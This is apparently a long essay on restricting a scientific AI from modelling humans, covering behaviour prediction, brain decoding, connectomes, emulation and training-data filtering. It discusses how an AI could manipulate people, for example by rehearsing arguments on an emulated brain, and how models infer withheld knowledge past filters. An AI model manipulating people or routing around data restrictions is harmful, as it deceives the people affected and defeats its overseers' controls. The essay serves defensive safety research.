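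Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Centaur lacks basic human limits and that predicting behaviour does not explain it. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that their tests found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from a person's. Marcel Binz has conceded part of this, telling The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind. His group did not answer Live Science's questions about Liu and Ding's work. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, later tested Centaur on further experiments outside its training data. It predicted people better than the model it came from, by a modest average of 0.28 standard deviations.

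A developer of restricted AI can set aside the objection about explanation, because a model can predict people without explaining their behaviour. The method is also easy to repeat. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) lists its requirements as a pretrained language model, a way to describe experiments in words, and a way to fine-tune the model on the results. Oh and Gobet used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to match the 70-billion-parameter Centaur at predicting new people in known experiments, though larger models still did better on unfamiliar experiments. Keeping a model small will therefore not stop it from learning to predict people if its training data include enough of their choices.

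### From people in general to one person

Most of these results concern people in general, but a manipulator may care about one particular person. Background facts about that person help very little with prediction. Binz and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, which covers 208,021 people, and gave language models each participant's age, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers where available. Predictions changed by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. This suggests that the diagnosis in a tissue donor's file does little to help predict that donor's next choice, at least with current models.

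A person's behaviour is more revealing. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people complete several tasks each, in sessions with a median length of 36 minutes. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from the same person's choices in another. Its predictions improved on Centaur's by about 0.06 to 0.12 bits for people who were not in its training data, when the two tasks were of different kinds. Part of that improvement may come from the model's training on the study's twelve tasks, but the researchers confirmed that it also depended on giving the model the right person's earlier choices.

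Interviews may reveal even more. *The AI interviewer* describes work by Park and colleagues, who built more than 1,000 AI agents from interviews with real people. The agents reproduced those people's answers to a large American social survey nearly as reliably as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. All of this work used ordinary words and choices rather than brain scans.

### Forecasting purchases from brain scans

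In 2007 Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned 26 people as they decided whether to buy discounted products. Brain activity just before each decision predicted it correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If every prediction were equally confident, that would amount to about 0.03 bits of information about each decision. Adding the scans to the shoppers' stated preferences improved predictions only slightly.

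Forecasts for whole markets look better. For *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), 30 people had their brains scanned while they decided whether to support projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, helped forecast which projects would get funded online weeks later, but the volunteers' own decisions did not. *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* lists similar forecasts for songs, advertisements and microloan appeals, and *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal* tried the approach on customers of a restaurant chain.

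A person's brain scan can forecast strangers' choices better than it forecasts that person's own choice. The proposed explanation is that people share a quick emotional reaction to an offer, then weigh it against their own circumstances. A student may like a £300 coat as much as anybody and still not buy it. *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) tested this idea in two experiments. Forecasts based on behaviour were more accurate when the volunteers represented the market well, whereas forecasts based on brain activity remained statistically significant regardless.

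This advantage of scans is real but narrow. It matters most when a company has only a small, unrepresentative group of volunteers, and less for large online shops, which have millions of sales records. The forecasts are also about crowds, so they are little help in predicting what any one customer will buy. They could still help an advertiser choose between two versions of a film, which is a mild form of steering.

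### Decoding words and predicting responses to film

Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published the best-known demonstration of decoding language from brain scans in 2023. Each of their three main volunteers listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers trained a model to predict that person's brain activity from the meaning of the words. To decode a new scan, their program used a language model to generate possible phrases, used the person's model to predict the brain activity each phrase would cause, and kept the phrases whose predictions best matched the scan.

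The decoder's output captured the gist more often than the exact words. When a volunteer heard a speaker say she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the decoder produced a sentence about a woman who had not even started learning to drive. It also worked to some extent on stories people only imagined. But a decoder trained on one person was barely better than chance on another, and volunteers could disrupt it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. Although what people hear or imagine is private, decoding it is different from predicting what they will decide.

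Other researchers predict in the opposite direction, from a film to brain activity. *Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes the 2025 Algonauts competition, which supplied scans of four people who had watched 55 hours of the comedy *Friends* and 10 hours of films. Entrants had to predict the same people's brain activity during films whose scans the organisers had withheld. In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) present the winning model, from Meta, which takes in a film's pictures, sound and dialogue. It uses existing AI models to process all three and learns how those models' internal signals correspond to activity across the brain.

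Such a model lets people test a video on a simulated brain without recruiting viewers. It could be a powerful tool for steering people if the simulated activity revealed what they do next. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (2026) tested this with a released version of TRIBE, trained on more than 500 hours of scans from over 700 people. The study reduced the predicted activity to one number per second, representing how strongly the video drove the whole brain. This number did not predict which moments viewers replayed. Predicting a brain's response to a video is still much less than predicting the viewer's behaviour, though the measure was crude and a better one may succeed.

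### What scans add to words and choices

None of these studies shows whether adding a brain scan would improve predictions from a model as strong as Centaur that already had a person's past choices. Developers need that comparison, and the evidence suggests the gain would be small. Centaur was never trained on brain data, but its internal signals predicted the scans of 94 people playing the treasure game better than Llama's did. Oh and Gobet cite work by Gao and colleagues showing that larger text-trained models also match human brain responses better. Much of the information in a scan about these tasks therefore seems to be available already from text and behaviour.

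An AI probably learns more psychology from ordinary text than from the rest of this tier put together. Llama came within 0.02 of the specialised cognitive models on new people without any special training on experiments. Binz and colleagues (2026) found that each new generation of text-trained models predicts people better than the last. The AI models that out-argued elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were general-purpose systems that needed no brain scans. The comparison is imperfect because a language model's training text almost certainly includes thousands of psychology papers, and Llama could also read each volunteer's earlier choices before predicting the next. Still, a developer who withheld every brain scan but trained a model on novels, forums and newspapers would be giving it the more revealing data.

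### Which human data to admit

Some of this tier is ordinary physics. An MRI scanner uses a strong magnetic field and radio waves to measure hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. Blood that has given up its oxygen is slightly magnetic and disturbs the measurement. When neurons become active, nearby vessels widen and bring in more oxygenated blood than the cells use, so the signal rises, typically peaking about five seconds later. A restricted AI can learn all of this and could use it to help design better scanners or study strokes.

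To analyse an experiment, researchers combine that slow blood response with a timed list of what the volunteer saw, heard or chose in the scanner. The list supplies the psychological information, but deleting it does not reliably remove that information from the data. A model might recover the missing events from the brain activity itself, as with the mouse recordings, and anyone with a copy of a film shown in the scanner can match it to the scan again. The developer should therefore leave out scans from experiments altogether.

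| Human data | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner physics and test scans of objects | Admit | They involve no person |
| Models of blood flow and oxygen | Admit | They work the same way whatever the person is thinking about |
| Brain anatomy and atlases | Admit with labels removed | Boundaries are useful, but names such as "language network" come from psychology |
| Anatomical scans of individuals | Admit with labels removed | The files may include diagnoses and test scores |
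| EEG of seizures and sleep | Admit with labels removed | Neither involves a choice, though patients' reports should go |
| Scans of people at rest | Exclude at first | Researchers often use them to compare personalities and abilities |
| Scans made during choices, films or speech | Exclude | They link brain activity to what people saw, heard or did |
| Models trained on such scans, including TRIBE | Exclude | They retain those links and can score new material |
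| Choices, surveys and interviews | Exclude | They are the best source for predicting people |
| Prospect theory and similar theories | Exclude | They help with steering, and need no brain data |

### The case for training AI on human brains

Mineault and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, would use much of the excluded material. They point out that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that people cope with unfamiliar conditions, explore fairly safely, grasp what others mean and cooperate. AI systems might be safer if they shared more of the mechanisms behind those abilities. Mineault and colleagues consider, among other approaches, fine-tuning AI systems on brain data and copying the brain's architecture and ways of processing information.

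The problem with Centaur gives this idea some support. A model that learns only from behaviour can reach the right answer through the wrong process, then fail when conditions change. Brain data could in principle help narrow down the process, but current scans lack detail, since each point in an fMRI image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. A faithful copy of human thinking would also include the ability to lie and manipulate, which Kumar and Garrabrant most wanted to keep out.

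Binz and colleagues (2026) found that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, makes the model worse at predicting people, and that the gap between raw and post-trained models has widened in newer models. Supporters of NeuroAI may see this as the loss of something valuable. People who want an AI without human models should take little comfort from it, because Centaur shows that a few days of further training can make a language model much better at predicting people.

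Kumar and Garrabrant advised designers either to model people very well or to avoid modelling them. NeuroAI attempts the first, but some of its methods would also suit a system restricted from modelling people. Mineault and colleagues also propose using neuroscience techniques to study what happens inside AI models. Researchers have already predicted a mouse's choice from the activity of its neurons, and an overseer could try similar statistical methods on a scientific AI to find out whether it is reasoning about people.

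## Whether human decisions could be worked out from cellular data alone

An AI restricted according to the tables so far would know a great deal about ion channels, synapses and anatomy, but very little about how people behave. The exclusions are only worthwhile if the system can't work out the missing knowledge. Few neuroscientists doubt that a person's decisions depend on their brain cells, so a complete enough description of the cells might contain enough information to predict the decisions. Whether a system could make those predictions depends on how much of that description is available and how well the system reasons.

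### The case for building up from cells

Eric Kandel shared a Nobel Prize in 2000 for tracing simple memories to molecules in *Aplysia*, a sea slug with about 20,000 neurons. The slug pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a spout that expels seawater, and does so more strongly after a shock to the tail. Kandel and his colleagues identified the cells responsible, then worked out the chemistry. The shock releases serotonin onto the ends of the sensory neurons, which closes some of their potassium channels. Each spike then lasts longer, more calcium enters, and more neurotransmitter reaches the motor neurons. Repeated shocks switch on genes, and the neurons grow new synapses, so the slug stays sensitive for weeks.

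Every step of that explanation is at the molecular level. Kandel took the same approach in *Principles of Neural Science*, a textbook used to train generations of neuroscientists. *A history of addiction through the six editions of Kandel's Principles* notes that readers should expect the textbook to lean towards basic biology over psychology, even on addiction.

The philosopher John Bickle defends what he calls ruthless reductionism, the view that scientists have explained a behaviour once they can change it by intervening on molecules. On this view, psychology is useful mainly for suggesting where to look. *Neurobiological reduction* distinguishes a weak form of reductionism from a strong one. In the weak form, neurons carry out everything the mind does, but psychological explanations remain independent. In the strong form, the properties of neurons explain what the mind does.

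Neither form implies that anyone could predict a behaviour they had never seen. Kandel's group started with a reflex they could watch and worked down to the molecules. Bickle's method is to intervene on molecules and then track the effects on behaviour. In both cases, researchers used behaviour to identify which of the thousands of molecules in a neuron mattered. An AI restricted to cellular data would have to work out the behaviour from the molecules without having observed it.

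### Why parts don't reveal their purpose

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues argue that neuroscientists should usually analyse a behaviour carefully before they look for the neural mechanisms behind it. They reject Bickle's view as too sweeping. Different circuits can produce the same behaviour, and one circuit can produce several behaviours. They also point out that people can understand chess without knowing what the pieces are made of.

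Krakauer and colleagues' best example is the mirror neuron, a type of cell that fires both when a monkey achieves a goal and when it watches another individual do so. Many researchers concluded that these cells let the monkey understand what the other individual intends. Krakauer and colleagues object that nobody had run a separate behavioural test to show that the monkey understood anything. An AI with cellular recordings but no behavioural data would have even less to check its interpretations against.

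In *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, Buzsáki (2020) criticises neuroscientists for taking words such as "memory" from everyday psychology and then searching the brain for a matching part, when the brain may not be divided up that way. If he is right, an AI that started from cells might arrive at categories that match none of ours. Its predictions would not necessarily be worse, but an overseer would find it harder to recognise that they were about people.

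In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a chip that people already understand, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, which gave Jonas and Kording a perfect connectome. They simulated the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, then applied standard methods for studying brains. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,565 removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 transistors do simple jobs such as addition, so it would be misleading to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The methods did not recover the account that computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it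 and carries it out.

Jonas and Kording's methods failed to explain the chip, but the simulated chip still ran the games. A model of human decisions can also work without anybody understanding it, as Centaur shows. The chip simulation worked because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, whereas neurons vary and are partly random. The simulation also needed the code for games such as *Donkey Kong*, which came on separate cartridges and isn't in the chip's wiring. In a brain, much of what a person has learned lies in the strengths of that person's own synapses, and a wiring diagram of a typical human brain would leave most of it out.

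Biologists have also struggled to predict social behaviour from a single molecule. *But What Behavior?* (Froemke, 2026), a response to Krakauer and colleagues, describes work on prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. Years of research had tied this bond to the hormone oxytocin. But when researchers disabled the gene for the oxytocin receptor, the voles still preferred their partners after five days together, whereas someone reasoning from the receptor alone would probably have expected no bond. A follow-up study did find a difference after only six hours together, so the receptor may help the bond form quickly.

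### What a fly's wiring predicts

The best evidence that structure reveals function comes from the fruit fly, because researchers have mapped its whole brain. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned that map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Each model neuron has a voltage that leaks back towards its resting level. An incoming spike pushes the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two cells. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets.

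Shiu and colleagues needed more than wiring to build their model. They added computer predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter, which determines whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours, and electrical properties from earlier work on flies. They left one number free, which set how strongly a single synapse affects the receiving neuron. They also knew from earlier experiments which neurons detect sugar and which one, called MN9, lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they activated the sugar neurons in the model, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 run of 100.

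They then predicted the effect of activating each of 106 cell types, and tested the predictions in flies by activating the neurons with light. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted not to, 4 also caused extension. The predictions were 95% accurate, but always predicting no movement would have been 87% accurate. Without the model, the uncertainty about each cell type's effect was 0.56 bits, and the model's predictions removed about half of it.

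The model also predicted responses to conflicting tastes. Bitter tastes would suppress the response to sugar, as they do in real flies. A less familiar group of taste neurons would discourage feeding but not stop a fly from going for strong sugar, and experiments confirmed this. Accepting or refusing food is a very basic decision, and researchers worked out part of it mainly from anatomy.

Shiu and colleagues left neuromodulation out of their model, which they suspect explains some of its wrong predictions. One cell type has a strong effect on feeding in real flies but almost none in the model. These cells make neuropeptides, small proteins that often act as neuromodulators. When the researchers disabled a gene the cells need to make them, the flies behaved as if the cells were silent. Hunger also works partly through neuromodulators, so the model cannot predict whether a fly that has just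 eaten will eat again.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled cells without knowing their electrical properties. They built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types involved in seeing motion, then trained it to detect motion in films to estimate the unknown properties of the cells and synapses. The activity of the model cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, although the training used no recordings of neural activity.

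They did supply the circuit's purpose. In Marr's terms, they provided the problem and much of the machinery, and training found a procedure that connects the two. Repeating this for the circuits behind human choice would require specifying what people are trying to achieve, and a description of people's goals is already a human model. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from the fly's wiring, without training, that six cell types help it see shapes. That is a step towards inferring purpose from structure, but in a part of the brain already known to serve vision.

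### The worm and the lobster

*C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, should be the easiest animal to predict because it has only 302 neurons. Biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, but three decades later Krakauer and colleagues still described the understanding of how this structure produces the worm's behaviour as frustratingly incomplete. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* mentions newer whole-brain models of the worm that build on its anatomy, but researchers also fitted these models to recordings of neural activity.

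Part of the reason became clear in 2023, when Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one by one and recorded how the others responded. The signals did not spread as expected from the wiring. Some neurons release chemicals that drift through the tissue and affect cells they share no synapse with. Neither the worm's connectome nor the fly's shows these effects.

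Another problem is that very different circuits can produce similar activity. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) modelled a circuit in the lobster's stomach that produces a repeating three-part rhythm to move the muscles there. Their model had three neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations. They then compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst of spikes. In 452,516 of the model circuits (2.2%), all 15 measures fell within the normal range. Among these circuits, six of the seven synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum, and every combination of neurons worked with at least some set of synapse strengths.

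A researcher who knows the settings of one particular circuit can still predict its activity from its cells, even if other settings would give the same rhythm. Using averages is less reliable, because a model neuron with the average properties of a group may behave unlike the members of that group, as Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed in 2002. The databases of cell properties that a restricted AI would learn from consist largely of averages over many animals.

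Prinz and colleagues also found that circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their neurons had different ion channels. This opposite result is worse for connectomics, because a map of synapses cannot tell such circuits apart. A later study of the same circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, suggests that the channels matter more than the synapses, at least for keeping this rhythm going.

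All of this rests on simplified models, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can settle how much real circuits vary. But the settings in newer models of the rhythm can vary about as freely. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, 7 of the 15 settings spanned more than 94% of the range the researchers allowed, even among circuits with closely matched timing.

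### From a cubic millimetre to a whole brain

The largest detailed map of human brain tissue described in this literature covers about a cubic millimetre. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) maps cortex from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy, which surgeons had removed to reach the tissue beneath. The researchers cut the sample into 5,019 slices, each about 34 millionths of a millimetre thick, photographed every slice with an electron microscope, and used AI to trace the cells from one slice to the next.

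According to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*, the piece is one-millionth of a whole brain. The rest is multiplication:

| | Mapped piece | Whole brain at the same density |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 57,000 | 57 billion |
| Synapses | 150 million | 150 trillion |
| Data | 1.4 petabytes | 1.4 zettabytes, or 1.4 billion terabytes |

The estimate is rough because the brain isn't uniform. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* reports about 16,000 neurons in the piece, which scales up to 16 billion for the whole brain. The usual figure is 86 billion, which is higher because the cerebellum packs in small neurons far more tightly than the cortex does. That is roughly 675,000 times as many neurons as in Shiu and colleagues' model fly.

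Tracing errors may be a bigger obstacle than storage. The tracing software joins cells that should be separate and breaks single cells into pieces. When Shapson-Coe and colleagues checked 104 neurons, the version of the map they used for their analysis needed about 760 corrections per neuron. At a hypothetical ten seconds per correction, one person would need about 17 working years to correct the neurons in this piece and 90 million to correct those in a whole brain. Better software should reduce this time enormously, but it still needs to improve a lot.

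The software also missed 11% of the synapses that excite other neurons and 35% of those that inhibit them. A simulation built on such a map would probably be far too active, because it would lack a third of its inhibition. Even a perfect map would be of dead tissue and would not record which ion channels sit in each membrane. The lobster models suggest that a simulation would need that information.

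Progress in mice is on a similar scale. By 2025 the MICrONS project had mapped about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex and matched it to recordings of about 75,000 neurons made while the mouse watched films. No published map covers a whole mouse brain, which is several hundred times larger. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that the team behind the human map would next work on the mouse hippocampal formation, a region important for memory.

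Maps like these already have uses that don't involve behaviour. *Ultrastructure of precapillary sphincters and the neurovascular unit* used the mouse map to study how small blood vessels control flow, and checked some of the findings in the human piece. A restricted AI could do the same kind of work. The worm and fly connectomes are also safe to admit. So are maps of small pieces of mouse and human cortex, once the developer has removed the donor's medical history, because a cubic millimetre of cortex without eyes, a hypothalamus or muscles doesn't make decisions.

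### Whole-brain emulation as a job for STEM AI

A whole-brain emulation would copy one brain in software so closely that the copy behaved as the original would, much as the simulated chip played its games. Nobody has come near this for a mammal. Shiu has since joined Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate brains.

If an emulation of a person ever worked, it would meet every part of the test for a human model, because it would predict that person's choices by running the same procedure the person does. It would also be exceptionally useful for steering that person. Somebody could try a thousand versions of an argument on the copy, resetting it each time, and then use only the best one on the person.

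This makes it very odd that Hubinger's example of how STEM AI might still help with alignment is whole-brain emulation. STEM AI's safety depends on not modelling humans "in any way", and he doesn't mention that a finished emulation would be a model of a human.

Dividing the work partly rescues the suggestion. A STEM AI could improve the microscopes, tissue preservatives, tracing software and computers, and practise on flies and mice, without learning what any person is like. People using other tools could then scan a human brain and run the emulation.

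The division fails when somebody has to check whether an emulation is faithful, because the only way to do so is to compare it with the person, for example by asking both about their memories or offering them the same choices. An AI that adjusts the emulation until the answers match is learning to model a human. That stage would have to stay outside the restricted system, along with any scan that covers a large part of a human brain. Early emulations would presumably also be faulty, and a faulty copy of a person might suffer, which Bostrom calls mind crime.

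Emulation would also probably arrive too late to help with alignment, even though emulated researchers might work on it much faster than people do. The microscopes and maps needed for emulation might reveal how the cortex learns long before anyone could copy a whole brain, and Byrnes fears that this would help people build powerful agents too early.

### Inferring what the data leave out

A system might not need to simulate anything if it could infer the missing facts from hints. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can do this. They gave each of five real cities an invented name, such as "City 50337", and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave the distance or direction between the disguised city and a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away, but none revealed which city it was. When asked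 directly after training, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. It also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

In another task, the models were trained only on the results of individual coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time with 90% confidence, so no single example could reveal the coin's bias. Treutlein and colleagues could correctly classify 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4 from the probabilities that the trained models assigned to each answer. The models also learned simple arithmetic functions from pairs of numbers and could often write down the rule, such as "add 14".

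GPT-3.5 struggled with more complicated functions and did poorly when the examples came from a mixture of two unnamed functions. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks where Treutlein and colleagues compared the two models. The researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to do this with dangerous knowledge, which would require much more complex inference.

The city experiment only partly resembles a restricted AI's situation, because GPT-3.5 already knew where Paris is and what people eat there. The researchers hid only the link between Paris and a made-up name. If they had removed every mention of Paris and France before the original training, the model might still have worked out the coordinates, but it could not have used them to work out the food. In 2025 Atticus Wang, Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside models that had learned from scattered hints and found that, in many cases,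 the training had mostly added a constant push towards a concept the model already had.

The experiment mainly shows that disguising terms doesn't work. A developer who replaces "antidepressant" with a code number can expect the model to infer what the number means if it has learned about antidepressants anywhere else. The same goes for gene names and the labels on mouse experiments. Removing a label protects very little unless the developer also removes the concept behind it, which is much easier for a system trained from scratch on selected science than for one that starts as a general language model.

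The coins are a closer match for human decisions, because a person's habits also show up as a lopsided record of individual choices. A 2025 follow-up by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues was an even closer match. They trained GPT-4o to pick the riskier of two options, using examples that never described the behaviour as risky. When they later asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself as bold. Training on choices alone had led it to describe a preference, which supports the decision to leave out all records of people's choices, even those thoroughly stripped of psychological terms.

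### What stronger reasoners change

Treutlein and colleagues did not let the models write out their reasoning. For comparison, they put up to 200 training examples into GPT-3.5's prompt, and it essentially failed the city and coin tasks. A current model that can reason at length or run code should find the city task easy. The distance from one known city places the hidden city on a circle, a second distance narrows it to two points, and a third usually identifies the right one. The 2024 results are therefore a poor guide to what a strong scientific AI could infer, especially when a problem has a clean mathematical solution.

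Better reasoning can't recover information that isn't in the data. The encrypted messages that Xu and colleagues describe contain the enemy's plans, so enough computation will reveal them. The lobster's synapses don't determine the rhythm without its ion channels, so the rhythm can't be worked out from the synapses alone. For any fact about people, a developer can ask whether the admitted data contain it in a hidden form or don't contain it at all.

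Some general facts about human decisions are implicit in cellular data and can be inferred. A system that knows human physiology and the theory of evolution can infer that people seek food, avoid injury and care about their children. It can probably also reconstruct the basic procedures for making choices. In the 1940s, statisticians worked out the most efficient way to decide between two hypotheses from a stream of noisy evidence. Their method was close to the drift-diffusion model, and they found it before anyone had recorded neural activity in a monkey making a decision. Computer science supplies the rule for learning from reward.

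The pattern of past research gives further hints about what people value. Suppose a chemistry database lists 5,000 compounds that block the serotonin transporter and only 50 for a similar protein that would be just as easy to block. Even with every mention of mood deleted, a good reasoner would conclude that people value some effect of blocking the transporter. To hide this, the developer would have to remove some of the chemistry data, and the hint is probably too weak to justify losing it.

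Other facts are missing from cellular data altogether. The numbers in prospect theory came from volunteers' choices and can't be derived from the properties of sodium channels. Cells in a dish don't reveal the price at which a particular man would sell his house, or his quarrel with the neighbour who wants to buy it. A system limited to the lowest tier could therefore form a rough picture of people as animals that learn from reward. That picture would work well for predicting obvious choices, such as taking a £10 note over a £5 one, but would add little to predictions of the choices a manipulator would care about.

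The greater danger is a reasoner that has already derived the decision procedures and then gets a small amount of human data. Ji-An and colleagues trained a network on many mice and could then model each mouse from far fewer choices. A strong reasoner that knew the procedures might likewise need less data on each person, since it would only have to estimate a few numbers. Task instructions, reviewers' comments and a few overlooked questionnaires might be enough. As reasoning improves, the cellular data remain about as safe, but the developer can safely let through less and less material about people.

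## Selecting the training data and testing what the model has learned

The tables so far sort neuroscience by kind of material, but a developer works with files, and one file often holds several kinds. Data filtering means removing chosen material from the training data before training. How well it works depends on which files the developer admits and how finely the filter divides them.

### Measurements alone, or papers too

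The most cautious developer would train only on measurements and structures, such as current traces, protein shapes, gene sequences and wiring maps. Apart from the behavioural labels in some databases, this material contains very little about people, and the developer can accept or reject most databases as a whole. AlphaFold 3 and the programs that fit equations to recorded currents already use roughly this approach.

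However, such a system could not follow written requests or explain in words why it expects a drug to bind, so its overseers would have less to check. It would also lack information that scientists record only in prose, such as which methods failed or why two laboratories disagree about the same channel.

Papers contain both measurements and arguments, and a system trained on them also learns to read. They also explain why the work matters, in neuroscience usually by mentioning a disease or a behaviour. A developer could pay people to copy the measurements into tables, but that would be slow and would lose the arguments. A system meant to propose experiments probably needs the papers themselves.

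### Why neuroscience papers resist sorting

A typical abstract, invented here as an example, begins with the structure of a GABA receptor and reports that a new compound prolongs the current through it. In brain slices, the compound makes neurons in the amygdala fire less. Mice that receive it spend more time in the centre of an open arena, and the last sentence suggests that the compound might help people with anxiety.

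The first half of the abstract belongs in a restricted AI's training data because it reports a useful measurement of a current. The second half should be left out because it would teach the system which receptor to act on to make somebody less anxious. The developer therefore can't get the right training data by keeping or deleting the whole abstract.

A list of forbidden words would not separate the two halves. It could catch "long-term depression", which is the weakening of a synapse, the "behaviour" of a channel in an electrophysiology paper, and "learning" in any paper that uses machine learning. Yet almost any list would miss "time in the centre", which describes a test of anxiety.

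Text about medicine is mixed with other text in much the same way. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, searched a large collection of educational web pages for medical tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. Only about 23% of the pages had none. A classifier applied to whole pages labelled 18% of them as medical, but only half the tokens on those pages were medical. Deleting those pages would therefore have removed as much non-medical text as medical text.

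### Cutting out passages instead of documents

Rathi and Radford wanted language models to learn biology but not medicine. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they had the resources to train were too small to show dangerous abilities. The task is also a good stand-in for neuroscience, because the unwanted field overlaps heavily with the wanted one.

The researchers began with an existing language model whose internal activity others had already broken down into about 16,000 features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 medical features with the help of AI models. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. A neighbouring token needed to activate only one of them, even weakly, to get the same label, so the label could cover a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", where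 only the last word is medical on its own.

Labelling everything this way would have cost too much, so they used a sample of labelled text to train a small classifier. It uses the words on both sides of a token to help distinguish a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. They ran the classifier over the whole training set and tried two ways of dealing with the tokens it marked. In removal, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker. In masking, they left the token visible but didn't train the model to predict it.

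They then trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they deleted whole documents instead, the fraction was only about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, a model trained with masking gave bullying and social media as causes.

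Rathi and Radford found that filtering the training data made the model slightly worse at biology, the field closest to the boundary between removed and retained material, but not noticeably worse at other sciences or at subjects outside science. The effect would probably be larger in neuroscience, because the boundary would run through the middle of the field. A model that has read nothing about what circuits do may be worse at predicting which cells in those circuits matter.

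Filtering also works much better when it starts early. When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering became about ten times less effective. A developer therefore can't rely on taking a general language model and filtering only the neuroscience it reads afterwards.

### Where neuroscience fell in the medical experiment

Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes neurology, neurological disorders and human physiology. It explicitly excludes psychology, psychiatry, mental illness and animal behaviour, and doesn't mention neuroscience. Their filter would therefore remove much of the research on epilepsy and keep the research on depression, which is nearly the opposite of what a restricted AI needs. A developer could reuse their method but would have to write a new definition and label new examples.

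They also tested whether a filtered model can distinguish topics within the field removed from its training data. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell neurology text from infectious disease text. Probes on models trained with token filtering did much worse at this than probes on an unfiltered model, but were almost as good at telling medical text from other text. The filtered models' internal activity seems to indicate that material is unfamiliar, but not what it is about.

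A model trained with removal can still learn to decline a whole field. After training to refuse health questions, it refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and it still answered ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. By analogy, a restricted AI could learn to decline any question about behaviour, but overseers could not rely on its internal activity to tell a question about a mouse's reward from one about a patient's mood.

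### Larger models and removable modules

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested document filtering on larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. They wanted to keep out knowledge that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Their stricter filter deleted any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. They found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models trained on the filtered data resisted learning the subject through 300 million tokens of further training on it.

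Keyword filtering works better for pathogens than for neuroscience, because texts that use pathogen terms are usually about pathogens. Losing 8% of a general collection also matters little when hundreds of billions of tokens remain. Neuroscience has far less text, and a blocklist containing "anxiety", "reward" and "choice" would delete many papers whose measurements the developer wants.

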